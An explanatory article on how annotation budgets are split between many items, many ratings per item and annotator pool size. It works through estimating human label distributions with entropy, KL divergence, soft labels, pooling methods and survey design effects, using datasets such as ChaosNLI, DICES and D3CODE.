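# Many annotators or many ratings each: how pool size and ratings per annotator shape what can be learned about human label distributions

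## Annotators, ratings and label distributions

Annotators label texts, images or the outputs of AI systems to train or evaluate machine-learning models. Each label that one annotator gives to one item is a rating. Annotators often disagree. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) collected five toxicity ratings for each of 107,620 social media comments, and all five annotators agreed on only 15% of them. The other comments have no obvious single label for a model to learn. One response is to train the model to predict the share of people who would call each comment toxic.

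Ratings cost money, so a study has a budget of ratings it can afford. Ten thousand ratings can come from 5,000 people who give two each, or from 50 people who give 200 each. The larger pool is a far better sample of a population, but the smaller one shows in much more detail how individual people judge.

### The rating table

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, a framework for measuring disagreement between groups of annotators, arrange such data as a table with items as rows and annotators as columns. Most cells are usually empty, because only a handful of annotators rate each item. Here is a small invented case with four comments and six annotators, where 1 means "toxic" and 0 means "not toxic":

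| | Ann | Ben | Cat | Dev | Eve | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | | |
| Comment 2 | 1 | | | 0 | 0 | |
| Comment 3 | | 1 | | 1 | | 1 |
| Comment 4 | | | 0 | | 0 | 1 |

If each of N items receives K ratings, counting the filled cells row by row gives N × K. If each of A annotators gives R ratings, counting the same cells column by column gives A × R. Both counts equal the budget B, so N × K = A × R = B. In the example, 4 × 3 = 6 × 2 = 12. Real tables are seldom this regular, but the identity still holds if K and R are averages.

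Once a study has fixed its items and its ratings per item, the only remaining choice is therefore the size of the annotator pool, and doubling the pool halves the number of ratings each annotator contributes. The share of cells with a rating is K/A, which is one half in the example and well under 1% in many large datasets, whose data are called sparse. A crossed design is the other extreme, in which every annotator rates every item.

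Even the toy table shows why sparse data are hard to interpret. Cat answered 0 for comments 1 and 4, perhaps because Cat is hard to offend or because the comments are mild. Ann and Ben both found comment 1 toxic, which suggests the first explanation, but two ratings are weak evidence.

### Label distributions, and how to measure them

An item's label distribution is the share of a population that would give it each possible label. Researchers observe only the shares among the K people who rated the item, which can differ considerably from the shares in the population.

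*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) includes an item that five annotators and a later group of 100 labelled very differently. Annotators read a short context and decided whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. In this item the context describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators said that the statement follows, but only 7 of the 100 new annotators did, and the other 93 chose "neither". If the true share were 7%, five random annotators would produce exactly three such answers about three times in a thousand. Chance could still explain the difference, because Nie and colleagues deliberately picked items with a bare three-out-of-five majority from a pool of about 10,000, which makes unusual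 samples more likely to be included. But the two groups of annotators may also have differed in who they were or in how they understood the task, in which case there would be two label distributions to estimate.

A report of a label distribution should name the population it describes. For *D3CODE*, a dataset on offensive language, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited between 516 and 554 people from each of eight world regions. The pooled shares therefore give Oceania about as much weight as the Indian cultural sphere, and they describe this balanced pool, which differs greatly from the world's population. The question matters too. Half of the participants read a definition of "extremely offensive" and the rest relied on their own.

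Entropy puts a number on how divided people are over an item. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the labels, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and largest when the labels have equal shares. One item in *Chaos NLI*, the data release for Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), has 76 ratings for "follows", 20 for "neither" and 4 for "contradicts". With base-2 logarithms, the three terms are 0.301, 0.464 and 0.186, which add up to 0.951 bits. An even three-way split would give 1.585 bits. Some authors, including Prabhakaran and colleagues, use natural logarithms, which multiplies every value by 0.693, so entropies from two papers are comparable only once the base is known.

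KL divergence measures how far a predicted distribution lies from the observed one. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, a study of how to spend an annotation budget, compute it for each item as

KL = Σ P(m) log(P(m) / Q(m)),

where P(m) is the human share of label m and Q(m) is the model's, and then average over items. It is zero when the two match. For another item in the release the human shares are 51%, 3% and 46%, and BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, predicted 50.03%, 5.33% and 44.63%. The divergence is 0.0065 in natural logarithms, a very close fit. On an item where people split 50 to 50 between two answers, the same model put 99.99% on one of them, and there the divergence is 3.91.

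Confident misses like that one dominate the average KL divergence. On the two-answer part of the data, BERT-Large picked the majority label more often than the smaller DistilBERT (68% against 61%), but it was much worse at predicting how the votes split, with an average KL divergence of 3.80 against 1.03.

### Why two ratings differ

A numerical rating can be modeled as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the item, an effect of the annotator, an effect of that annotator's response to that particular item, and noise.

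The item's part is the plainest. Some comments strike nearly everybody as toxic and others almost nobody.

An annotator's general tendency is how freely or sparingly they use a label regardless of the item, measured as the probability that they give that label to an item drawn at random from the set. Kumar and colleagues found that the odds of calling a random comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others whose remaining traits were the same, and that 30% of all participants would not have removed any comment they saw. The intra-annotator correlation, ρ, is the fraction of rating variance that these tendencies account for after item averages are removed.

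People also react to particular items in ways their general tendency would not predict. Someone relaxed about swearing may be strict about a joke that mocks their religion. *Who and What?* (2026), a statistical analysis of D3CODE and other data, found effects of annotator traits that depended on the wording of the text. These effects are differences between groups, and purely personal quirks would add further variation.

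Response noise, the variation in what the same annotator says about the same item on different occasions, can be large. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Unlike noise, annotators' general tendencies and their reactions to particular items would remain if everyone answered again, and together they make up persistent disagreement. In a table with one rating per cell, however, each rating combines the annotator's reaction to the item with noise, and the two can't be separated from that rating alone.

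### Error or information

Researchers disagree about what a split vote is. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, sorts their methods into two camps.

The first camp resolves disagreement, on the assumption that each item has one right label and that ratings are imperfect readings of it. In 2022, Plank described majority voting as still the most common way to do this. A more elaborate method is the model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which estimates the right labels and each annotator's error rates together. Other researchers discard items with low agreement. These methods suit questions such as whether a picture contains a bird.

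Nie and colleagues treat disagreement as a property of the population, as do Plank and the researchers who call their approach perspectivism. Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between plausible answers and kept "error" for things like slips of attention. Xu and Jurgens write the contrast between the two kinds of model in symbols. Models that assume a single hidden label z for each item describe the probability of a rating given z and the annotator's parameters, so they can represent an ambiguous item only as unreliable annotators. Models that treat disagreement as a property of the population aim to estimate p(y | x), the distribution of labels y that the population would give to item x.

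In practice the second camp also has to worry about error. Nie and colleagues blocked annotators who scored below 75% on test items where more than 95% of people had agreed. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people judge the safety of chatbot conversations, then removed 19 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. An annotator who sincerely found every conversation safe would also have given them all the same label. Such an annotator is unlikely here, since experts thought more than half of the conversations at least debatable, but the rule still excludes people at one end of the range of individual tendencies.

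### What real designs look like

The sizes of five well-known datasets are as follows, with missing quantities calculated from N × K = A × R. ChaosNLI, by Nie and colleagues, has three parts, each with its own annotator count.

| Dataset | N | K | A | R | Total ratings | Cells filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 350 | 123 | 123 | 350 | 43,050 | 100% |
| Stanford toxicity | 107,620 | 5 | 17,280 | 31 (but see below) | 538,100 | 0.03% |
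| D3CODE | 4,554 | 33 | 4,309 | 35 | 150,702 | 0.8% |
| ChaosNLI, two-answer part | 1,532 | 100 | 1,903 | 81 | 153,200 | 5% |
| ChaosNLI, SNLI part | 1,514 | 100 | 1,639 | 92 | 151,400 | 6% |
| ChaosNLI, MNLI part | 1,599 | 100 | 1,744 | 92 | 159,900 | 6% |
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 243,329 | 1 | 90,051 | 2.7 | 243,329 | 0.001% |

DICES-350 is the only crossed design. Without the 19 excluded annotators, it has 104 ratings per conversation and 36,400 in total. Prabhakaran and colleagues report 582,400 for the same data because they count each annotator's answers to 16 safety questions per conversation separately.

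The published counts for the Stanford data of Kumar and colleagues are inconsistent. The same five people rated all 20 comments in a batch, so 107,620 comments make 5,381 batches and 26,905 batch assignments. Divided among 17,280 annotators, that is an average of 31 comments each. Yet *Jury Learning* (2022), which trained a model on these data, reports that only a small fraction of annotators rated more than 20. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) reports a mean of 22.35 for a sample of 5,002 annotators, and that sample was drawn by first choosing comments at random, which favours people who rated many comments and would tend to raise the mean. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) confirms that most comments have five ratings, so the number of annotators is probably the wrong figure. For planning, a little over 20 is the better estimate of R,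 the number of ratings per annotator.

The total number of ratings that Prabhakaran and colleagues report for D3CODE almost exactly matches its design. Each of the 4,309 participants saw 40 items, 5 of which were attention checks, and 4,309 × 35 is only 113 more than the reported total. The figure of 24 ratings per item often given for D3CODE is the guaranteed minimum, three from each region. The total seems to include answers of "I do not understand this message", about 4% of the whole, which have a separate code in the files released by Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024). Those files also identify the annotator behind each rating, so anyone can rebuild the full table of items by annotators. That isn't possible with the ChaosNLI release, whose documented format gives label counts for each item but no annotator identifiers.

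Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe the votes up to January 2024 in *Chatbot Arena*, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports more than 3 million votes by 2025. Because users write their own questions, each item in effect has one annotator, which makes differences between annotators hard to separate from differences between their questions. By contrast, an older preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, listed by Chiang and colleagues, has 338,704 conversations from 143 people, an average of nearly 2,400 each.

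### What a study may want to know

A platform deciding what to do about one contested comment needs that comment's label distribution, which takes many ratings of the comment. A regulator who asks how often the public would call comments toxic needs the population average over all comments, so the estimate for each comment can be quite rough.

Neither quantity shows how individual tendencies are spread. In one hypothetical population, everyone calls a random half of all comments toxic. In another, half the people call every comment toxic and the other half call none toxic. Every comment splits 50 to 50 in both populations, so collecting one rating from each person would produce the same data, even though everyone's tendency to call a comment toxic is 0.5 in the first population and either 0 or 1 in the second.

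A personal content filter has to predict whether one particular reader would object to the next comment, so that reader's own ratings matter most.

"Better" can mean that more users prefer a model or that it brings users a greater average benefit. If 60 users in 100 slightly prefer model A and 40 strongly prefer model B, A wins the vote, but B may well bring the greater average benefit. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, take average benefit as the target, and for that purpose they consider it a serious limitation that Arena has fewer than three votes per user.

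## Choosing how many ratings each item gets

Suppose that a platform wants the label distribution of one contested comment, and that a share p of its users would call the comment toxic. The platform asks K of them, chosen at random. Each rating is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The observed share is the average of K independent ratings, and averaging divides the variance by K. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed share and the true one:

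√(p(1 − p) / K).

If 30% of users would call the comment toxic, the standard error is about 0.20 with five ratings, 0.14 with ten and 0.05 with a hundred. Halving it takes four times as many ratings. A small sample can also miss the minority altogether, or turn it into a majority:

| Ratings (K) | Standard error | Chance that nobody says "toxic" | Chance that most say "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 | 34% | 22% |
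| 5 | 0.20 | 17% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 3% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.05 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Weerasoriya, Ororbia and Homan (2021), in *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators*, consider three to ten ratings enough to find an item's majority label but far too few to estimate its distribution. When annotators are divided, even the majority label is less reliable than this suggests. If the annotator pool splits 70–30 on a comment, five ratings will give the wrong majority label about one time in six.

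The formula assumes a random draw from the right population, and extra ratings can't correct for a pool that differs from that population. The formula also applies to only one item at a time. Averages over many items have a further source of error if the same annotators rated them all.

### Small samples understate disagreement

Entropy calculated from only a few ratings is, on average, lower than the population's entropy. A single rating always gives an entropy of zero, however divided the population is.

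The size of the shortfall follows from the shape of the formula. Each label contributes −p log p, a curve that bends downwards, so random errors above and below p lower its average height. For small errors, the loss is half the curve's bend, 1/p, times the variance of the observed share, p(1 − p)/K. That comes to (1 − p)/(2K) for each label. The shares of all m labels sum to 1, so the losses add up to

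shortfall ≈ (m − 1) / (2K)

in natural-log units. A 70–30 split has an entropy of 0.611. Samples of five ratings give 0.491 on average, a shortfall of 0.12 where the formula predicts 0.10. With three labels the predicted shortfall is 0.2 at K = 5, 0.1 at K = 10 and 0.01 at K = 100. Labels that nobody would choose don't count towards m, and the approximation is poor for labels so rare that K ratings would usually miss them.

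Small numbers of ratings per item distort comparisons between datasets most. Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, list an average entropy of 0.343 for a set of Reddit posts with about three ratings each and 0.746 for a set of tweets with ten each. With four possible labels and three ratings, the measured entropy could be too low by as much as 0.5, which is more than the Reddit average itself. The two averages therefore don't show whether people agree more about the Reddit posts than about the tweets.

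The same amount appears in KL scores. A model that predicted the population's distribution exactly would still have an average KL divergence of about (m − 1)/(2K) from the shares among K annotators, where m is the number of labels. With three labels, the best achievable score is thus around 0.2 on a test set with five ratings per item and 0.01 with a hundred.

### Training on 3 to 100 ratings per item

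A model that learns from thousands of items can tolerate errors in individual labels because many of the errors cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured this tolerance using 3,113 ChaosNLI items with 100 ratings each, training on 2,179 items and testing on 467.

For each training item, Kohli drew 3, 5, 10, 20, 50 or all 100 of the ratings and turned them into a soft label, a training target that gives each answer its share of the drawn ratings. Kohli trained DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, on these soft labels and, for comparison, on hard labels, which put all the weight on the majority answer. Kohli averaged the results over five starting points for the model and five random draws of ratings.

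Kohli tracked KL divergence from the human distribution, and also entropy correlation, which is the correlation across test items between the entropy of the model's prediction and the entropy of the human ratings. Entropy correlation is high when the model is unsure about the items that divide people and confident about the rest. The percentages below show the share of the improvement from hard labels to 100 ratings that each K achieved.

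| Ratings per training item | KL divergence | Entropy correlation | Share of KL gain | Share of correlation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.232 | 0.482 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.569 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.588 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.608 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 0.633 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 0.648 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 0.652 | 100% | 100% |

Ten ratings per item are nearly enough for a low KL divergence. For identifying contentious items, for instance to send them to human moderators, between 20 and 50 is a better target. These thresholds are approximate because they varied with the model's starting point. The KL gain first passed 90% at 10 or 20 ratings, and the correlation gain at 20 or 50.

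Other measures have their own thresholds. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) studied polarization, the extent to which opinions about an item form opposing camps, and found that estimates became only slightly more reliable beyond 20 annotators per item.

#### Could the model simply be made less confident?

Soft labels might help only because they stop the model from being overconfident. Label smoothing can do that without extra ratings, by taking a fraction α of the weight off the majority label and spreading it evenly over all labels, regardless of which other labels the annotators chose. If it worked as well as soft labels, there would be no reason to pay for more ratings.

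Kohli tried five label-smoothing strengths (α) from 0.05 to 0.5. KL divergence was 0.226 with hard labels, 0.175 with the best smoothing and 0.136 with soft labels. Smoothing brought essentially no improvement in the entropy correlation, which ranged from 0.446 to 0.489, compared with 0.487 for hard labels and 0.643 for soft labels. With a larger model, RoBERTa-large, the entropy correlation was again higher for soft labels (0.615) than for smoothing (at most 0.366).

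The reason is that smoothing trains the model to be equally unsure about every item, which shows when the test items are sorted by how much people disagreed. With α = 0.3, KL divergence was 0.177 on each of the clearest, middle and most divided thirds. Soft labels scored 0.121, 0.121 and 0.167. Heavy smoothing, with α = 0.5, beat soft labels on the most divided third (0.143), but its error on the clearest third (0.265) was more than twice that of soft labels.

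Kohli then checked the result on fresh ratings by building the training targets from 80 ratings per item and scoring every model against the other 20. Soft labels still did better than the best smoothing, with a KL divergence of 0.171 against 0.212 and an entropy correlation of 0.577 against 0.417. Both KL scores are nearly 0.04 worse than before, which is about what a noisier test target should add, since the formula gives 0.05 for 20 ratings and 0.01 for 100. Kohli describes these as held-out annotators, but without annotator identifiers we can't rule out that the same person supplied a training rating for one item and a test rating for another. The check also covers only the comparison with smoothing, not the curve from 3 to 100 ratings.

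#### Why the two measures level off at different points

Kohli's explanation is that KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the majority label, which a few ratings estimate well, while entropy depends on the whole distribution, including the rarer labels. The raw data fit this. Entropy calculated from 3 ratings per item correlates at only 0.44 with entropy from all 100. The correlation rises to 0.74 with 10 ratings and 0.85 with 20.

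That can't be the full story, because the gap also appeared where there were only two labels. Kohli repeated the experiment on DICES-990, a collection of 990 chatbot conversations that at least 58 annotators each had judged safe or unsafe. Three ratings gave 90% of the KL gain but 62% of the correlation gain, and ten gave 96% and 83%. With two labels, the majority's share determines the entropy completely, so rare labels can't be what holds it back. (Kohli calls this replication exploratory. The task, the number of items and the balance of labels all differ from ChaosNLI, and there was no smoothing comparison.)

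The smoothing results suggest a second reason. The best smoothing achieved 57% of the KL gain without any information about which items divide people. Much of the gain therefore comes from learning how unsure to be on average, and a few ratings on each of two thousand items are enough for that. Learning this doesn't improve entropy correlation, which depends only on differences between items, and those are harder to detect through the noise.

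Two features of the design limit what a planner can conclude from the curve. Kohli kept all 100 ratings for each validation item. These items determine when training stops, so a project that could afford only ten ratings per item throughout might do somewhat worse. More importantly, the training items were the same at every K. Raising K from 3 to 100 increased the total from about 6,500 ratings to 218,000, and Kohli didn't test spending the extra money on new items instead.

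### Borrowing ratings from similar items

If an item has only five ratings, a researcher can pool them with ratings of other items that people seem to judge in the same way. Twenty items with five ratings each provide 100 ratings. If all twenty share one label distribution, pooling cuts the standard error from 0.20 to 0.05.

If the items in a group have different true shares, the pooled share is wrong for each item by that item's distance from the group average, and more ratings won't fix it. Judged by squared error, even quite rough groups help when each item has few ratings, but almost any grouping does harm when each has many. For shares near 0.3, pooling twenty items improves the estimate for an item whose true share lies within about 0.20 of the group average at K = 5 ratings per item, within 0.14 at K = 10, and within 0.04 at K = 100.

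#### Clusters and neighborhoods

Liu and colleagues proposed this kind of pooling in 2019 under the name population-level label distribution learning. They treated each item's ratings as a small sample from a population, clustered items with similar ratings, and gave every item in a cluster the same pooled distribution. They then trained a second model to predict the pooled distributions from the text. The approach assumes that a population divides in only a few ways on any given question.

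In 2020, Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan, in *Neighborhood-Based Pooling for Population-Level Label Distribution Learning*, dropped the clusters and pooled each item with all the items whose observed distributions lay within a chosen KL divergence of its own. On one question about 2,000 job-related tweets, KL divergence fell from 1.088 without pooling to 0.021. We can learn little from this drop about any single tweet, because they scored the predictions against the pooled labels. With the chosen radius, the median tweet shared its ratings with 967 of the 1,000 tweets in the training set, so nearly every tweet had nearly the same target, which made the targets easy to predict.

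In *Subjective Crowd Disagreements*, Weerasooriya and colleagues present CrowdOpinion, a method that groups items by their ratings, their text or a weighted mix of the two. This time, predictions were compared with each item's own observed distribution. Clustering on ratings alone beat training without pooling on all six tasks, sometimes by a lot (1.092 to 0.427 on the same question about tweets) and sometimes barely (2.011 to 1.987 on Reddit comments with 28 possible emotions). Adding the text made little difference on most tasks.

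Better estimates can't explain all of the benefit of pooling. One of the six datasets consists of Facebook posts with an average of 862 reactions each, so the sampling error for a typical post is already below 0.02 and the estimates have little room to improve. KL divergence still fell on this dataset, from 0.857 to 0.684. Perhaps a limited set of pooled targets is easier to learn from 1,000 training posts.

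#### When pooling fails

Posts with similar wording can draw different reactions. One of the Facebook posts reports in flat, factual language that a child was taken into the water 15 hours ago and that the search is now for a body. It drew 795 "sad" reactions. When CrowdOpinion clustered on reactions alone, the model gave "sad" a probability of 0.910. That probability fell to 0.165 when the clustering also used the text, and to 0.126 when the text was given more weight. Such failures barely change the average scores.

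On the Reddit posts, which have about three ratings each, the best clustering that used text gave a KL divergence of 0.991, worse than the 0.889 without pooling. This is despite the fact that borrowing ratings from posts with similar text should help most when each post has so few of its own.

Pooling on ratings alone also has a weakness, because it groups items by what a few annotators happened to say. A comment that splits the population evenly and one that most people find harmless can both get one "toxic" rating out of five.

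Weerasooriya, Ororbia and colleagues (2023), in *Disagreement Matters*, tried to pool ratings across annotators as well as items. Their model, DisCo, learns from item-annotator pairs and predicts a new item's label distribution by averaging its predictions over all the annotators in its training data. Measured by KL divergence, DisCo did better than a clustering method on three of seven tasks and worse on four. Clustering mostly did better on tasks with many labels to choose from. Weerasooriya and colleagues suspect that each dataset has its own "sweet spot" between pooling too few ratings and pooling irrelevant ones.

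Methods that assume one right label per item treat minority views as errors, so they estimate label distributions poorly. Kohli applied the Dawid-Skene model to samples of ratings from the DICES data. On DICES-350, the model assigned more than 99% probability to a single label for 98% of the conversations. With ten ratings per conversation, its estimates had a KL divergence of 4.29 from the full distribution, compared with 0.32 for the plain observed shares.

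#### Borrowing only as much as necessary

A newer approach adjusts the amount of pooling to the data. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, predict how three annotators will label the emotion in the next turn of a conversation, given some of the ratings of the current turn. Making a separate forecast for each pattern of known ratings requires many examples of every pattern, while using one shared table for all patterns hides real differences between them. The paper mixes the two, giving the separate forecast a weight of c/(c + h), where c is the average number of training examples per pattern and h is a constant tuned on separate data. The mixture was never more than 0.002 worse than the better of the two alternatives, and it beat both where examples were scarcest.

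Kohli tested an even simpler correction, which adds a third of a rating to each of the three labels before calculating the shares. This prevents an unseen label from getting a share of exactly zero, which would greatly increase KL divergence. At ten ratings per item, the correction lowered KL divergence to 0.137, almost the same as the 0.136 for 100 ratings. Entropy correlation was still lower, at 0.617 against 0.640. With only three real ratings per item, adding a full rating to each label raised KL divergence from 0.160 to 0.209.

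### More items, or more ratings per item?

A model that reads text already pools information across items, because what it learns from one item changes its predictions for similar ones. This gives a theoretical argument for collecting few ratings on each of many training items. The usual training loss for an item is −Σ p̂ log q, where p̂ is the observed share of a label and q is the model's prediction. Since p̂ enters only as a multiplier, an item with ten ratings has the same effect as ten copies of the item with one rating each. Even with a single rating per item, training moves the model towards the population's distribution on average. Spreading ten ratings over ten items keeps this property and trains the model on ten texts instead of one.

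The argument holds only if each single rating comes from a randomly chosen annotator. It fails for majority votes, because the model then learns 100–0 for an item on which annotators split 70–30.

Early experiments, by contrast, favored giving some items several ratings. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (Zhang, Gong and Choi, 2021) compared two ways to allocate 150,000 labels. One model trained on 150,000 items with one label each. Another trained on 145,000 such items plus 500 items with ten ratings each, so a thirtieth of the labels went to those 500 items. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, KL divergence was 0.572 for the first model. For the second, it was 0.370 when training mixed both kinds of item and 0.216 when the items with ten ratings came last. Agreement with the majority of the 100 annotators rose from 57.8% to 64.6%.

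However, the densely rated items also resembled the test items in difficulty and in the kind of judgement behind their labels, and either similarity could account for much of the gain. The 500 densely rated items and the test items all came from ChaosNLI, whose items had only bare majorities. The single labels came from the much larger SNLI and MNLI training sets, where most labels record what a sentence's writer was asked to produce, not how a random reader judged it.

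Another part of it was confidence. In a run with more data, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the single-label model with one number, chosen so that its predictions were as uncertain on average as people are. That lowered KL divergence from 0.799 to 0.324, about three quarters of the way to the 0.180 achieved with densely rated items. A project needs some densely rated items, though not many, to know how uncertain people are.

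Zhang and colleagues also compared the two designs without mixing them. With 1,000 labels in total, 500 items with two ratings each gave a KL divergence of 0.453 on the SNLI part, and 1,000 items with one label each gave 0.467. Their repeated runs typically varied by up to 0.02, so the two designs did about equally well. They didn't claim that more ratings per item would give better results with larger budgets, where a model benefits from more varied examples. In the mixed designs, giving the densely rated items 5, 10 or 20 ratings made no difference to KL divergence, although the item counts they list for two of those three mixtures don't add up to the stated budget.

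Later results tend to favour labelling more items over collecting more labels per item, but they come from other kinds of task. In *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), a study of finding objects in images, repeated labels on one dataset were worth their cost only with training methods designed for several annotators. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) trained search models on a fixed number of labels produced by a language model. Labelling one relevant passage for every query gave better top results than labelling two for half of the queries, three for a third or four for a quarter. A passage's relevance is less a matter of opinion than a comment's toxicity, so neither result carries over directly.

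Wen and colleagues address the question of opinion more directly. In three collections of conversations with emotion labels, they hid one annotator's rating of a turn and predicted it from the other annotators' ratings of that turn. Knowing one other rating multiplied the typical probability given to the hidden rating by 1.79, 1.78 and 1.20 in the three collections, and knowing a second multiplied it by a further 1.25, 1.20 and 1.07. The predictions didn't use the text of the conversations, so a model that reads the text would probably gain less from the first rating.

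They then compared spreading a budget evenly over all turns with giving some turns three ratings and the rest none. The ratings served as evidence for an already trained forecaster, which was tested on how well it predicted the next turn's ratings. The even spread gave better predictions in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and the difference was significant in 14. Because the ratings weren't used for training, the result supports the general principle of diminishing returns more than any particular design for training data. A policy that sent ratings to the turns with the largest predicted gain did better than the even spread at every budget in two datasets and worse in the third.

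No experiment so far has varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item together, with random annotators and items from one source. Until one does, the best guess for training data is to collect a few ratings on each of many items and keep them as separate ratings or soft labels, not reduce them to a majority vote.

For test items meant to measure how well a model predicts label distributions, adding items makes the average score steadier, but only more ratings per item can shrink the inflation of (m − 1)/(2K). If the aim is to decide which of two models is better, a large budget can be better spent on new items than on repeated ratings, according to a result by Dorner and Hardt that *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites.

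## Dividing the ratings among many annotators or few

Five randomly chosen people provide the same evidence about one comment whether they rate a thousand other comments or none. The standard error for that comment depends on K, the number of people who rate it, but not on R, the number of ratings each annotator gives.

Pool size matters once a study combines items. Suppose that 1,000 comments get five ratings each, and that 30% of the population would call each comment toxic. If the same five people rate every comment and are stricter than most, nearly every estimate will be too high, and averaging over the comments will not remove the error. If 5,000 people rate one comment each, the errors from strict and lenient raters largely cancel out. The estimate for a single comment has a standard error of 0.20 in both designs. If raters' overall strictness or leniency accounts for a tenth of the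 variance among ratings of the same comment, the standard error of the average over all the comments is about 0.065 with five people and 0.0065 with 5,000.

### The variance of an overall average

Call the part of a rating that neither the item nor the annotator's general tendency explains the residual. If σ_I², σ_A² and σ_E² are the variances of the item effects, the annotator effects and the residuals, and all three are independent, the average of all B ratings in a balanced design has variance

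σ_I²/N + σ_A²/A + σ_E²/B.

The study draws N item effects, A annotator effects and B residuals, and each kind of effect averages out over its own number of draws. In *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, Owen (2007) derives a general version of this formula that allows for empty cells, so it also applies to sparse data.

Suppose a platform buys 10,000 ratings to estimate how often the public would call its comments toxic. The ratings have a variance of 0.21, of which differences between comments account for 20%, differences between annotators for 8% and the residual for 72%. With 100 annotators and 2,000 comments, the estimate has a standard error of 0.014, and differences between annotators account for 82% of its variance. With 5,000 annotators, the standard error falls to 0.0063, and differences between comments become the largest source of error. Rating 10,000 comments once each, instead of 2,000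 comments five times each, then lowers the standard error to 0.0048.

### The effective number of ratings

Often the items are fixed, as in a benchmark, and the aim is to learn what a population would say about exactly those items. The item term then drops out. Let σ² = σ_A² + σ_E² be the remaining variance and ρ = σ_A²/σ² the intra-annotator correlation. Since A = B/R, the other two terms are

σ_A²/A + σ_E²/B = (σ²/B) × (Rρ + 1 − ρ) = (σ²/B) × [1 + (R − 1)ρ].

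If every rating came from a different person, the variance would be σ²/B. The factor in square brackets, known as the design effect, is the penalty for using people more than once. Dividing B by it gives the effective number of ratings. For 10,000 ratings and ρ = 0.1:

| Annotators (A) | Ratings each (R) | Design effect | Effective number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 20.9 | 478 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.9 | 917 |
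| 1,000 | 10 | 1.9 | 5,263 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1.1 | 9,091 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 |

The effective number of ratings from a pool of A people can't exceed A/ρ, however many ratings they give. For 100 people at ρ = 0.1, that limit is 1,000. Ten ratings from each person give an effective number of 526, and 100 from each raise it to only 917.

Survey statisticians use this formula for cluster sampling. Interviewing twenty people in one village is cheaper than visiting twenty villages, but neighbors resemble each other, so each further interview in the same village adds less information. Ratings from the same annotator also tend to resemble each other, so each further rating from that annotator adds less too.

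Generalizability theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, applies the same reasoning to several sources of variation at once. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes how to estimate the variance due to each source from existing data, then calculate how many items and annotators a planned study needs for a target reliability. Which sources matter depends on the question. If every annotator rates every AI system in a ranking, a lenient annotator raises all the scores alike, so differences in how annotators respond to particular systems matter more than general leniency.

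Researchers sometimes ignore the fact that items share annotators. Homan, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2022), in *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame*, assume that annotators are drawn independently for each item, and believe this does little harm in large datasets as long as no annotator sees many items. The design effect measures how much repeated ratings from the same annotators increase the variance of an overall average. At ρ = 0.1, two ratings per annotator add 10% to the variance and eleven double it.

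The difference is large in real datasets. The table below applies two values of ρ to three designs, assuming equal workloads and, for the Stanford toxicity data, 22 ratings per annotator.

| Dataset | Ratings | Ratings each (R) | Effective number, ρ = 0.1 | Effective number, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity | 538,100 | 22 | 174,000 | 74,000 |
| D3CODE | 150,702 | 35 | 34,000 | 13,000 |
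| DICES-350, after exclusions | 36,400 | 350 | 1,000 | 340 |

DICES-350 has 104 ratings per conversation, which gives it by far the most precise label distribution for each item. But for estimating how often the population would call these conversations unsafe, the whole dataset is no more informative than about 1,000 independent ratings.

### Unequal workloads

On most crowdsourcing platforms, a few people do much of the work. Owen's formula covers this case by replacing R with

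w = (sum of the squares of the annotators' rating counts) / B,

the workload of the annotator behind a typical rating. Suppose that 100 annotators share 10,000 ratings, but ten of them give 550 each and the other ninety give 50 each. The average workload is still 100, but w is 325, and at ρ = 0.1 the effective number of ratings falls from 917 to 299. In a set of more than 100 million film ratings from Netflix, Owen puts w at about 646 for customers.

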